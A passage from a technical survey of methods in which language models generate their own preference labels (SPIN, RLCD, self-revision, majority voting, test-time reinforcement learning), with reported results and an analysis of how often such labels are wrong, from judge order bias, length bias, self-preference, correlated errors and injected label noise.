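where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. With $\lambda=2$, each round would halve the remaining difference in log-probability, up to a constant for each prompt, so the gains should shrink from round to round.

SPIN's gains shrank in later rounds. Chen, Deng and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model already trained on the demonstrations, and used 50,000 of the same prompts. Its average over six benchmarks with known answers rose from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32 and the last two about 1 point together. Further ordinary training on the demonstrations added less than 1 point, so contrasting them with the model's own answers accounted for some of the improvement. DPO on about 62,000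 pairs labelled by GPT-4 gave roughly the same average as the first round of SPIN.

The demonstrations come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its makers generated with OpenAI's models, although the paper describes them as human data. The chosen answers therefore carry an external signal from another company's system. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well the model can perform.

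### When the demonstration is the worse answer

Before the model reaches that ceiling, some of its answers will be better than the demonstrations, and SPIN will still reject them. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Direct Nash Optimization* and tested it. They trained Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds, using answers from GPT-4 Turbo as the demonstrations. In their own method, GPT-4 Turbo also compares the answers, and a pair is used for training only if one answer clearly wins, whichever answer that is. A restricted version keeps only the pairs in which the demonstration wins.

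| Training | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| SPIN: demonstration always chosen | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Only pairs that the demonstration clearly wins | 19.2% | 21.6% |
| All pairs with a clear winner | 25.0% | 22.6% |

In the last round, the restricted version had 9,900 new pairs, while SPIN would have made about 100,000 from the same prompts. The filter also removes close calls, so not all of the other 90,000 are mislabelled. But in the full method, the model's own answer beat GPT-4 Turbo's in 64% of that round's new pairs. After the adjustment for length, removing the doubtful pairs accounts for 5.4 of the 6.4 points between SPIN and the full method.

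This comparison favours the methods that use GPT-4 Turbo's labels, because GPT-4 Turbo also scores the benchmark. On MT-Bench, SPIN scored slightly higher than the full method, at 7.55 against 7.48. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, fell from 63.5% to 44.8% with SPIN and to 54.2% with the full method. In the original SPIN trial, it had risen by more than ten points. SPIN still more than doubled the starting model's win rate, so a rule that gives many doubtful labels can help while the demonstrations are better on average than the model's own answers. DNPO, a later method, rechecks the labels and adds noise to training to keep this kind of loop from stalling.

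### Good and bad answers on request

Both answers can come from the model if the instructions differ. *RLCD* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, follows methods such as Constitutional AI but replaces the step in which a model labels pairs against written principles. The model answers each request under two prompts, which might differ only in the words "harmless" and "harmful". RLCD labels the answer to the first prompt as chosen and the answer to the second as rejected.

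Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's barking dog. Given the "harmless" prompt, the model suggests a friendly conversation, and given the "harmful" one, it suggests shouting over the fence at night. The label is correct in this case because the model followed both instructions.

*RLCD* gives two criteria for choosing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the prompts should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that the answers do not differ in unrelated ways. These criteria can conflict, because a stronger instruction to answer badly widens the gap in quality but may also make the answer shorter or odder, and the model then learns those differences too.

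Even with well-matched prompts, some labels will be wrong. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with the same spread under both prompts. If the two averages are one standard deviation apart, the "bad" answer is better in 24% of pairs. This falls to 8% if the gap is two standard deviations, and rises to 50% if the model ignores the instruction. A model with strong safety training may well ignore a request to be harmful. *RLCD* reports that its training amplifies the contrast between the prompts more than baselines with similar prompts do.

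*Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), first circulated as "Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?", uses such pairs without training on them. Its method, AlignEZ, starts from a model without instruction tuning. For each query, the model describes a helpful agent and a harmful one (or, for writing tasks, a creative one and a dull one), then answers in the manner of each. AlignEZ discards pairs whose answers are too similar in the model's internal representation. It computes the directions in which the two representations differ most across the remaining pairs, then shifts the model's activations along these directions in five layers while the model answers.

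With GPT-4 as the judge, the edited model's answers won more often than they lost in 87.5% of the combinations of model and task, and the average net win was 7.2 percentage points. Answers from two other editing methods did so in 75% and 56% of combinations, even though those methods used preference data labelled by people.

These gains are a poor test of whether the labels were right. AlignEZ finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which picks out the axes along which the differences between paired answers are largest. Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of their difference but doesn't change the axes. So the method depends on the two personas differing in a relevant way but hardly on which of them counts as better, whereas DPO depends on both.

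### A revised draft over a first draft

A third way to get a better and a worse answer from one model is to have it revise its own work. *SGPO* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to write a draft and, under a different instruction, to improve it. For example, a draft might explain that the sky is blue "because light scatters", and the revision might add that air scatters short wavelengths more strongly. The model then trains on the pair with DPO, with the revision as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one.

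Lee and colleagues aim for small, visible improvements. They argue that SPIN's demonstrations can be too different from anything the model would write, and cite earlier evidence that a very large gap between chosen and rejected answers makes training harder. A revision stays close to the draft, so the model can plausibly learn to write it directly.

The reported gains over DPO for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were up to 16.0% in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 17.3% on Arena-Hard. For Llama-3-8B, the largest gains on the same benchmarks were 6.3% and 13.9%. As in the trials in which a model judges itself, a language model scores the answers on both benchmarks.

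The improver relies on two external signals. First, GPT-4 Turbo is given demonstrations and revises a small set of the model's answers, and the model learns to imitate these revisions. Later, the model is also given demonstrations when it makes its training pairs. Both signals make a real improvement more likely. Without them, the assumption that a second draft is better would depend on the model's ability to detect its own mistakes. If a draft correctly gives 17 × 24 as 408 and the revision changes it to 398, the rule still marks the revision as chosen.

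### The most frequent answer over a rare one

For problems with a short final answer, agreement among samples can replace the instruction to revise as the way to order a pair. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* because of evidence that language models are poor at judging their own solutions to problems with one correct answer. They assume that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions should scatter over many answers while correct ones reach the same answer.

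The model writes $k$ solutions to a problem, and each gets as many votes, $V$, as there are solutions with its final answer. The chosen solution $y^+$ has the most votes and the rejected solution $y^-$ the fewest. Problems whose leading answer falls below a threshold drop out. The loss for each pair then gets the weight

$$w=\frac{V(y^+)-V(y^-)}{k}.$$

If five of eight solutions to 17 × 24 give 408, two give 398 and one gives 418, a solution ending in 408 is chosen, the one ending in 418 is rejected, and the pair's weight is $(5-1)/8=0.5$. If five solutions had given 398 and one 408, the label would be wrong but the weight would still be 0.5. The weighted loss combines the DPO loss with a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen solution.

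Prasad and colleagues trained the version of Llama-3-8B without instruction tuning for two rounds. The figures below are the accuracy of a single answer. MATH is a set of competition problems for secondary-school students.

| Source of the training signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Pairs ranked by ArmoRM, a reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Imitation of majority solutions, without pairs | 56.7% | 17.0% |
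| Pairs ranked by votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Pairs ranked by the answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Pairs ordered by votes gave results within a point of pairs ordered by the answer key on both benchmarks. Weighting the pairs contributed only a little to this, since the same pairs with equal weights reached 62.6% and 18.7%. The required vote share mattered more. On MATH, raising it from 10% to 50% widened the accuracy gap between chosen and rejected solutions from 18 to 57 points and lifted the first round's result from 15.4% to 17.4%, although the number of pairs fell from 6,700 to 1,800. At 70%, the gap was 68 points, but fewer than 700 pairs remained and the result dropped to 14.8%.

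The first round raised the accuracy of a majority vote over eight answers on GSM8K from 51.8% to 71.5%. In the second round it fell to 71.1%, while the accuracy of single answers rose by another three points. The second round seems to have made the model give its majority answer more consistently without finding new correct ones. A third round brought minimal further gains. Samples also became so uniform that the developers had to draw extra samples with more randomness to find an answer to reject.

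Part of the improvement on GSM8K may come from a base model learning to finish its solutions in the expected form. A trial with the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The model was trained on the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, without their solutions, and its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 11.6% to 18.1%. Accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2% on the easy puzzles and from 0.4% to 2.5% on the hard ones.

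The loop used some outside help. For GSM8K and MATH, Prasad and colleagues used held-out labelled problems to choose the threshold and the best checkpoint, and they had the instruction-tuned model write additional problems for the base model.

### Programs that behave alike

Correct programs can look different, so a vote on their text would fail. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (Zhang, Cheng and Hu, 2026) compares their outputs instead. The model writes 15 programs for each problem, and the developers run them on test inputs without knowing the correct outputs. A program's consensus score is the share of programs that give the same output as it does, averaged over the inputs. The developers pair the highest-scoring program, as the chosen answer, with up to three lower-scoring ones as rejected answers, and weight each pair in DPO by the chosen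 program's score.

To see how this works, take five programs that should count the primes up to and including $n$.

| Programs | Output for $n=10$ | Output for $n=11$ | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct programs | 4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| One that stops before $n$ | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| One that counts 1 as a prime | 5 | 6 | 0.2 |

The rule chooses one of the correct programs and rejects the two faulty ones with a weight of 0.7. If three of the five had counted 1 as a prime, it would have chosen one of those three.

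Before making pairs, Zhang and colleagues drop the problems on which the programs disagree most, as well as those on which all programs behave identically, since these offer no contrast. Identical behavior can mean that the model has mastered the problem or that it makes the same mistake every time.

| Average score on four benchmarks | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
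| Before training | 34.5% | 61.6% | 71.6% |
| Consensus pairs, no filter or weights | 33.7% | 60.1% | 71.8% |
| Consensus pairs, filtered and weighted | 35.7% | 63.3% | 74.4% |

Without the filter and weights, consensus labels lowered two of the three scores. For CodeLlama, removing only the filter lowered scores more than removing only the weights, so the choice of problems mattered more than the weight given to each label. The filter cut DeepSeek-Coder's training set from 46,734 examples to 6,372.

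The dataset's hidden test answers made it possible to check whether agreement among programs indicates correctness. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.72 with the share of correct programs for Qwen2.5-Coder and −0.71 for DeepSeek-Coder, but only −0.33 for CodeLlama. Agreement is therefore a poorer guide to correctness for CodeLlama, the weakest of the three models and the one with the most to learn. Running the programs adds a small external signal, because a program that crashes gets a score of zero. The filter's threshold adds another, because Zhang and colleagues chose it using a separate set of problems as validation data.

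### Majority votes as rewards for a group

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the same vote without forming pairs. Zuo and colleagues train the model on the questions it will be tested on, without an answer key, and reward every sample that matches the majority. In the 17 × 24 example, the five samples that give 408 receive the reward, and the update uses all eight samples, whereas a single preference pair would use two.

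Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model can do better than the majority votes of the model it started from. This is possible because TTRL takes a new vote at every step, from the updated model. Wang and colleagues later ran TTRL on five models and six benchmarks. It raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and ended in collapse in three. Results on two of the benchmarks show that the outcome can depend heavily on the questions.

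| Model | MATH-500, before → after | MMLU-Pro maths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed |

MATH-500 questions require free-form answers, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. Wrong answers can spread less widely over ten options, so the assumption behind the vote is weaker there. This may explain part of the difference, but not all, since the two strongest models on MMLU-Pro did improve.

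Wang and colleagues separate two reasons a vote can go wrong. The first is bad luck in sampling. If there are two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a vote among five samples picks the wrong answer in 32% of cases, and a vote among 65 does so in about 5%. The second is the problem described earlier, a model whose most likely answer is wrong, which more samples do not fix. The vote share can be high whether the majority is right or wrong, so thresholds and weights mainly protect against bad luck in sampling.

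Later papers describe the consequences for training. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the correct answer is not always the most frequent one, especially on complex problems, and the vote discards every minority solution, whatever its quality. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that a narrow majority amplifies noise. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains more of the vote each round.

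| Method | What must hold for the label to be right | Typical wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration over own answer: SPIN, Chen, Deng and colleagues | The demonstration is better than the model's answer | The model has overtaken the demonstration, and its better answer is rejected |
| Answer to a good prompt over answer to a bad one: *RLCD*; AlignEZ, Adila and colleagues | The model follows both prompts, and the answers differ mainly in the intended quality | The model ignores the bad prompt, and chance decides which answer is better |
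| Revision over first draft: Lee and colleagues | Revising repairs more than it damages | The revision replaces a correct statement with an error |
| Frequent over rare final answer: Prasad and colleagues | Wrong solutions scatter over different answers | Many samples share one mistake, and a rare correct solution is rejected |
| Common over rare program behaviour: Zhang and colleagues | Faulty programs fail in different ways | Most programs miss the same special case |
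| Reward for matching the majority: TTRL, Zuo and colleagues | The model's most likely answer is correct | The popular wrong answer gets 1 and every correct sample gets 0 |

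## How often self-made labels are wrong, and why

Every labelling method described so far sometimes produces wrong labels, whether the model scores its own answers or a rule picks the most frequent one. The error rate is hard to measure in a working loop, because developers mostly use these loops where they have no correct labels. Most measurements therefore test a language model on pairs of answers written by other models, where people or an answer key have already determined which answer is better.

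Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, provide one of the few measurements of how often a model's labels for its own training are right. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to interpret people's behaviour in video clips and conversations. When the model's sampled answers disagreed, a frozen copy of the starting model wrote short tests that would favour one answer over another, such as whether the speaker is smiling, and checked them against the clip. The answer with the most support became the label. With one test, the label was right for 54% of the sentiment examples, barely better than guessing between positive and negative. With twelve tests, it was right for 69% of the sentiment examples and 66% of the humour recognition examples. Although about a third of the labels were still wrong, the trained model's scores on both tasks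 rose by about six points.

Judges make errors at similar rates on other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models with three of the strongest commercial ones on the same pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compared a language-model judge with the votes of people who chatted with two models side by side. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with reference labels, and its results imply the range in the last row.

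| Judge | Pairs | Labels that differ from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues | 400 from RewardBench | 34% |
| The same five models | 300 on safety, from PKU-SafeRLHF | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, Hossain and colleagues | 400 from RewardBench | 8% |
| The same three models | 300 on safety, from PKU-SafeRLHF | 29% |
| One language model, *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* | 155,577 from chat users | 32% |
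| Three Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, Shaik and colleagues | 534 from JudgeBench | 37–47% |

The commercial models' error rate more than tripled between the two sets, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The causes of the errors also matter, because only some errors average out over many judgements.

### Close calls and unstable verdicts

When two answers are almost equally good, small influences decide the label. Yagubyan (2026) deliberately created such cases in *The Coin Flip Judge?* by pairing strong answers from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o to 29 questions. Two OpenAI judges scored each answer separately, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges also compared each pair directly 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own most common verdict. Most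 of this instability came from a minority of questions. The median rate per question was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, these rates include order effects as well as random variation.

When two answers are close in quality, a wrong label does little harm by itself, since either answer would make a reasonable example. But if the judge has to pick one every time, any bias that decides these cases, such as favouring the longer answer, becomes a pattern in the training data.

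Verdicts can also vary when the order stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge changed its verdict on an item about 2.9% of the time across repeated runs at temperature 0, a setting that should always select the most probable next token. Shaik and colleagues ran their models on their own hardware with deterministic settings and saw no changes in 100 repeated comparisons. Some of the variation at temperature 0 therefore probably comes from the service that runs the model.

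Repeated judging can remove most of this variation. In Yagubyan's data, the majority from 11 verdicts matched the majority from 50 verdicts 95% of the time on average, and the unstable questions needed 15 verdicts to reach that rate.

### The order of the answers

Swapping the two answers in the judging prompt often changes which one wins. Shaik and colleagues measured how often this happened on two benchmarks.

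| Judge | Verdict changes on JudgeBench | Verdict changes on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistency rates of 76% for Llama3-8B, 44% for a Qwen3-4B model and 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 1,120 pairs. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries and chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

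If the two responses are shown in random order, a verdict that depends only on the order is right half the time. A judge that changes its verdict on 40% of pairs when the order is swapped would therefore mislabel about 20% of all pairs for this reason alone. Asking again in the same order does not help, but asking in both orders shows which verdicts change. Some developers keep only the verdicts that stay the same. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), for example, describes training a judge of images and text only on its verdicts that were correct in both orders.

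The filter removes close to a third of the JudgeBench pairs for the most consistent judge and half for the least consistent one. Shaik and colleagues found that the judges' first verdicts were right on 47–51% of the pairs the filter would remove and on 60–69% of the rest, so more than 30% of the surviving labels would still be wrong. Loops that score each answer separately avoid order effects but are still subject to the other sources of error.

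### Length and confident style

A preference for long answers affects labels in every format, including separate scores and implicit rewards, which is why DICE needed a length penalty. Reward models also seem to score by length when their labels offer no better signal. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on human comparisons after randomly swapping some of the labels. When half were swapped, the labels carried no information about quality, and the resulting scores ranked answers by length rather than randomly.

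A stronger judge does not necessarily remove length bias. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on UltraFeedback pairs selected in several ways, then checked how closely the models' implicit rewards tracked length. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores did not reduce the correlation, but choosing those with a large implicit-reward margin reduced it the most and kept the rewards close to GPT-4's scores.

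There is less evidence on confident wording than on length, partly because it is harder to measure. Confident wording could matter most when the judge cannot check the content, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer may then look better than a hesitant argument for the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) suggests that a preference for certain styles of persuasion, acquired in post-training, may explain why some models favour their own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

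### A preference for the model's own text

Many studies had found that judges favour their own answers, but a judge may do so only because it cannot tell which answer is right. To separate this from self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than another model and measured how often it still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a third model and measured how often the judge voted for that one. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

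| Judge | Benchmark | Votes for its own worse answer | Difference when a third model wrote the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 52.8% | +10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

After this correction, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. The large models in the table are exceptions, although each failed fewer than 60 questions on MMLU.

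Some of the remaining preference may come from style and authorship labels. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that response style and the judge's post-training data both influence the preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models assess choices from a shared list of story constraints, which carry no writing style. The preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the choices. Judges gave higher scores to choices labeled as their own, whether or not the label was true.

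A model that labels its own pairs wrote both answers, so a general preference for its own text largely cancels out, though a preference for the answer more typical of its writing would not. The votes for worse answers in the table are more relevant to self-labelling, because they show that a judge is often unreliable on questions it answers wrongly itself.

### Errors that the policy and the judge share

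Even separately developed models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. A model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. The effect was often larger for models from the same company.

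Hossain and colleagues estimated how much evidence such errors remove from a vote. If $n$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they carry roughly as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Their main panel combined five models with two judging prompts each, and its correlation of 0.21 reduced ten judges to about 3.5. Two versions of one Qwen model that differed only in the random seed used for training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

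A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 71% of the time, would be correct on about 80% of pairs. The three commercial models averaged 71% accuracy on the safety pairs, but their majority vote was correct on only 68%.

If the policy and judge are the same model, their errors can overlap even more. A model that has learned a false fact can write it into an answer and then approve the answer because it matches what it learned. Developers can counter a bias about order or length by swapping the answers or controlling their length, without knowing which answer is correct, but exposing a shared factual error usually takes information that the model lacks. The wrong answer that the judge accepts is also one that the policy often writes.

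For example, suppose a model labels its own answers by majority vote. On one question, it gives the correct answer in 40% of its samples, the same wrong answer in 50%, and various rare answers in the remaining 10%. On a second question, it is again correct in 40% of samples, but its errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers. The table gives the chance that the most frequent answer is wrong, with ties broken at random.

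| Samples in the vote | One wrong answer in 50% of samples | Six wrong answers in 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 15 | 66% | 14% |
| 65 | 80% | under 0.1% |
| 255 | 95% | under 0.1% |

A single sample can be equally reliable on two questions, yet voting may help on only one of them. Voting removes errors that scatter independently across different answers, but when errors concentrate on one answer, more votes make the wrong label more certain.

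Ong and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this when they ran majority-vote training with 4 and then 16 samples per question. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects a user's preferences, the score fell by 8 points with 4 samples and by 26 with 16. Two other tasks went from small gains to small losses, but sentiment went from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.0. They attribute the losses to wrong majorities. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they do not report how often the votes were right and using more samples also changes the update.

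Some labelling errors can be corrected even when the same model is both policy and judge. In cases where the frozen model, asked directly, preferred a wrong answer to a correct one, breaking the comparison into tests reversed the preference 43% of the time on humour and 50% on sentiment. In those cases the model had the information it needed, but the direct question did not bring it out. The test-based method can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones, so these percentages do not measure net improvement.

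### Taking the best and worst of several answers

Pairing the highest-scoring of $N$ answers with the lowest-scoring one, as Yuan and colleagues did, avoids many close calls. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, give an argument for this. Let $P_\theta(a\succ b)$ be the judge's probability that answer $a$ is better than $b$, and let $P^*(a\succ b)$ be the true probability. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The selected pair $(y_+,y_-)$ has the highest probability according to the judge, so for any other pair

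$$P^*(y_+\succ y_-)\ \ge\ P_\theta(y_+\succ y_-)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ P_\theta(a\succ b)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ P^*(a\succ b)-2\varepsilon.$$

With enough samples, some pair will have an almost certain winner. The label of the selected pair is then correct with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$, or 80% if $\varepsilon=0.1$.

Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and the judge adds an independent error with the same spread. The judge then labels 75% of random pairs correctly, compared with about 89% of pairs made from the best and worst of four answers and about 96% of pairs made from the best and worst of eight.

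Pace and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, using a judge trained on human comparisons. Adding the judge's labels for random pairs to a reward model's training data lowered its accuracy from 70.9% to 70.2%. Adding pairs made from the best and worst of 64 answers instead raised it to 72.5%. This supports the selection argument, but because the judge learned from human comparisons, it does not show that an unaided model would rank its own answers well enough.

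The proof's weak point is its assumption that the judge's error is small for every pair. Choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers that the judge greatly overrates. If one answer in 50 has a feature that always earns the top score, the chosen answer has that feature on 4% of prompts when $N=2$, 15% when $N=8$ and 73% when $N=64$. Pace and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no sign of it up to $N=64$. Their judge stayed fixed while it labelled each batch. In a self-labelled loop, training on such pairs would make the feature more common in the next round.

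### What confidence filters remove

A confidence filter drops pairs when the judge is uncertain, meaning that the score gap is small, the vote is narrow or the probability is near one half. Pace and colleagues got further gains by keeping only labels that the judge gave a high probability. These filters mainly remove pairs that the judge rates almost equally and labels that would be likely to change if the pair were judged again.

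Suppose a model answers 100 questions and labels them by majority vote. On 80 questions, 90% of its samples agree on the correct answer. On another ten, 90% agree on a wrong answer. On the last ten, the samples are split and the vote is right half the time, so 15% of the labels are wrong overall. Requiring a vote share of at least 70% removes the split questions and lowers the error rate to 11%. It keeps all ten questions on which the model is confidently wrong, and a stricter threshold of 85% would keep them too.

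A second judge may not catch these errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines the most confident mistakes of Jev, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge. Three language models graded the same 84 items and repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate would be 50% if the errors were independent.

A large score gap can be a sign that a label is wrong. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared Mistral-7B's scores with GPT-4o's on 400 safety prompts, adding the prompts in order of how widely the scores for their answers varied. Agreement dropped sharply once the set included more than about a third of the prompts. *SPA* therefore discards prompts with very high variation as well as those with none. A rule that keeps the prompts with the widest gaps could retain many that this filter removes.

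### Human disagreement and hard prompts

When a model and a person label a pair differently, the model is not always wrong. Yagubyan cites earlier research in which people judged generated text inconsistently in about 20% of comparisons. Clearer criteria can reduce disagreement. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), two annotators used detailed rubrics to compare records of AI agents' work, and their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. If both choices are equally common, that means they agreed on about 86% to 93% of pairs.

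Noise in human labels lowers even a good judge's rate of agreement with them. The judge in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* disagreed with 32% of the chat users' votes. If any two users would agree on 80% of those pairs, and the users' errors are independent of the judge's, the judge would disagree with the users' consensus on about 27%. But if the judge and the users share a preference, such as for longer answers, the agreement rate overstates the quality of the judge's labels.

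An average error rate also doesn't show which prompts are mislabeled. A judge that mislabels 5% of 80 easy prompts and 70% of 20 hard ones has a seemingly tolerable error rate of 18%, but most of its labels on the hard prompts favor the wrong answer. The rate among training pairs can be higher, because a prompt yields no pair if the model answers it correctly every time. If half of the easy prompts drop out this way, the error rate among the remaining pairs rises to 27%.

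## Experiments that add label noise, and losses built to tolerate it

Developers can't tell from an error rate alone how much the errors harm the trained model. To measure the harm, researchers start with labels they trust, swap the chosen and rejected answers in a known share of pairs, and compare the resulting models. This isolates the effect of wrong labels, but the researchers choose which labels to make wrong, and most have chosen them at random.

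### How much random noise costs

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) published an early study on language models, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They trained T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters, to summarise online posts and to answer in dialogues. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, which they paired at random. A reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the correct labels and later compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

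The researchers added label noise in three ways: flipping every label with the same probability, making flips more likely when the two scores were close, and adding Gaussian noise to the scores before comparing them. They tuned each method to give flip rates from 5% to 50%. Up to a flip rate of about 30%, raising the rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a flip rate of 45% but made it worse at 50%.

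At the same flip rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal damage, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the rate rather than the type. But in all three, the chance of an error depends at most on how close the answers are in quality, so none of them biases the labels toward a feature such as length.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model did not reduce the damage from label noise. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results worse. Discarding pairs with low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of noise.

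Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theoretical account of why moderate noise does so little harm. They study training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. Each prompt is represented by $d$ numbers inside the model, and the prompts fall into two groups with opposite correct answers, each one token long. The representations in each group cluster around their own direction, and $\gamma$ measures how tightly. Each of the $N$ labels flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$. If the two directions are far enough apart and

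$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

then, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. The flip rate determines whether this bound applies but does not appear in it. Wrong labels cancel some of the correct ones, which makes the average training step shorter but leaves its direction nearly unchanged. With $d=4096$, the exponential term is about 0.02 at $\gamma=0.1$ and below one in a million at $\gamma=0.2$. Quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the distance between one half and the highest flip rate the bound allows. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the expected error is 50%.

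Im and Li checked the clustering assumption on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements written to test for particular personality traits. The representations had nearly equal lengths, and their average cosine similarity to their group's mean was 0.96. In one test, they trained the model on statements about a willingness to make "acausal trades", using DPO and two related losses, and averaged the results over ten runs. They report that noise lowered accuracy at different rates depending on how the data were distributed, as the theory predicts.

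One-token answers are very different from essays or proofs. The assumption that flips are independent matters more for self-labelling, because wrong labels cancel out only if correct ones outnumber them among similar prompts.

### Noise over several rounds

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds to see whether damage from label noise builds up. They began with human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset. After each round, the model wrote new answers, the reward model UltraRM-13B labelled them, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

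In ordinary iterative DPO, the model from one round becomes the reference for the next. TPMM-DPO instead uses a weighted average of the parameters of all the models so far, with learned weights. The two methods are identical in round 1. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Labels flipped | Round 1, both | Round 2, ordinary | Round 3, ordinary | Round 2, TPMM-DPO | Round 3, TPMM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
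| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
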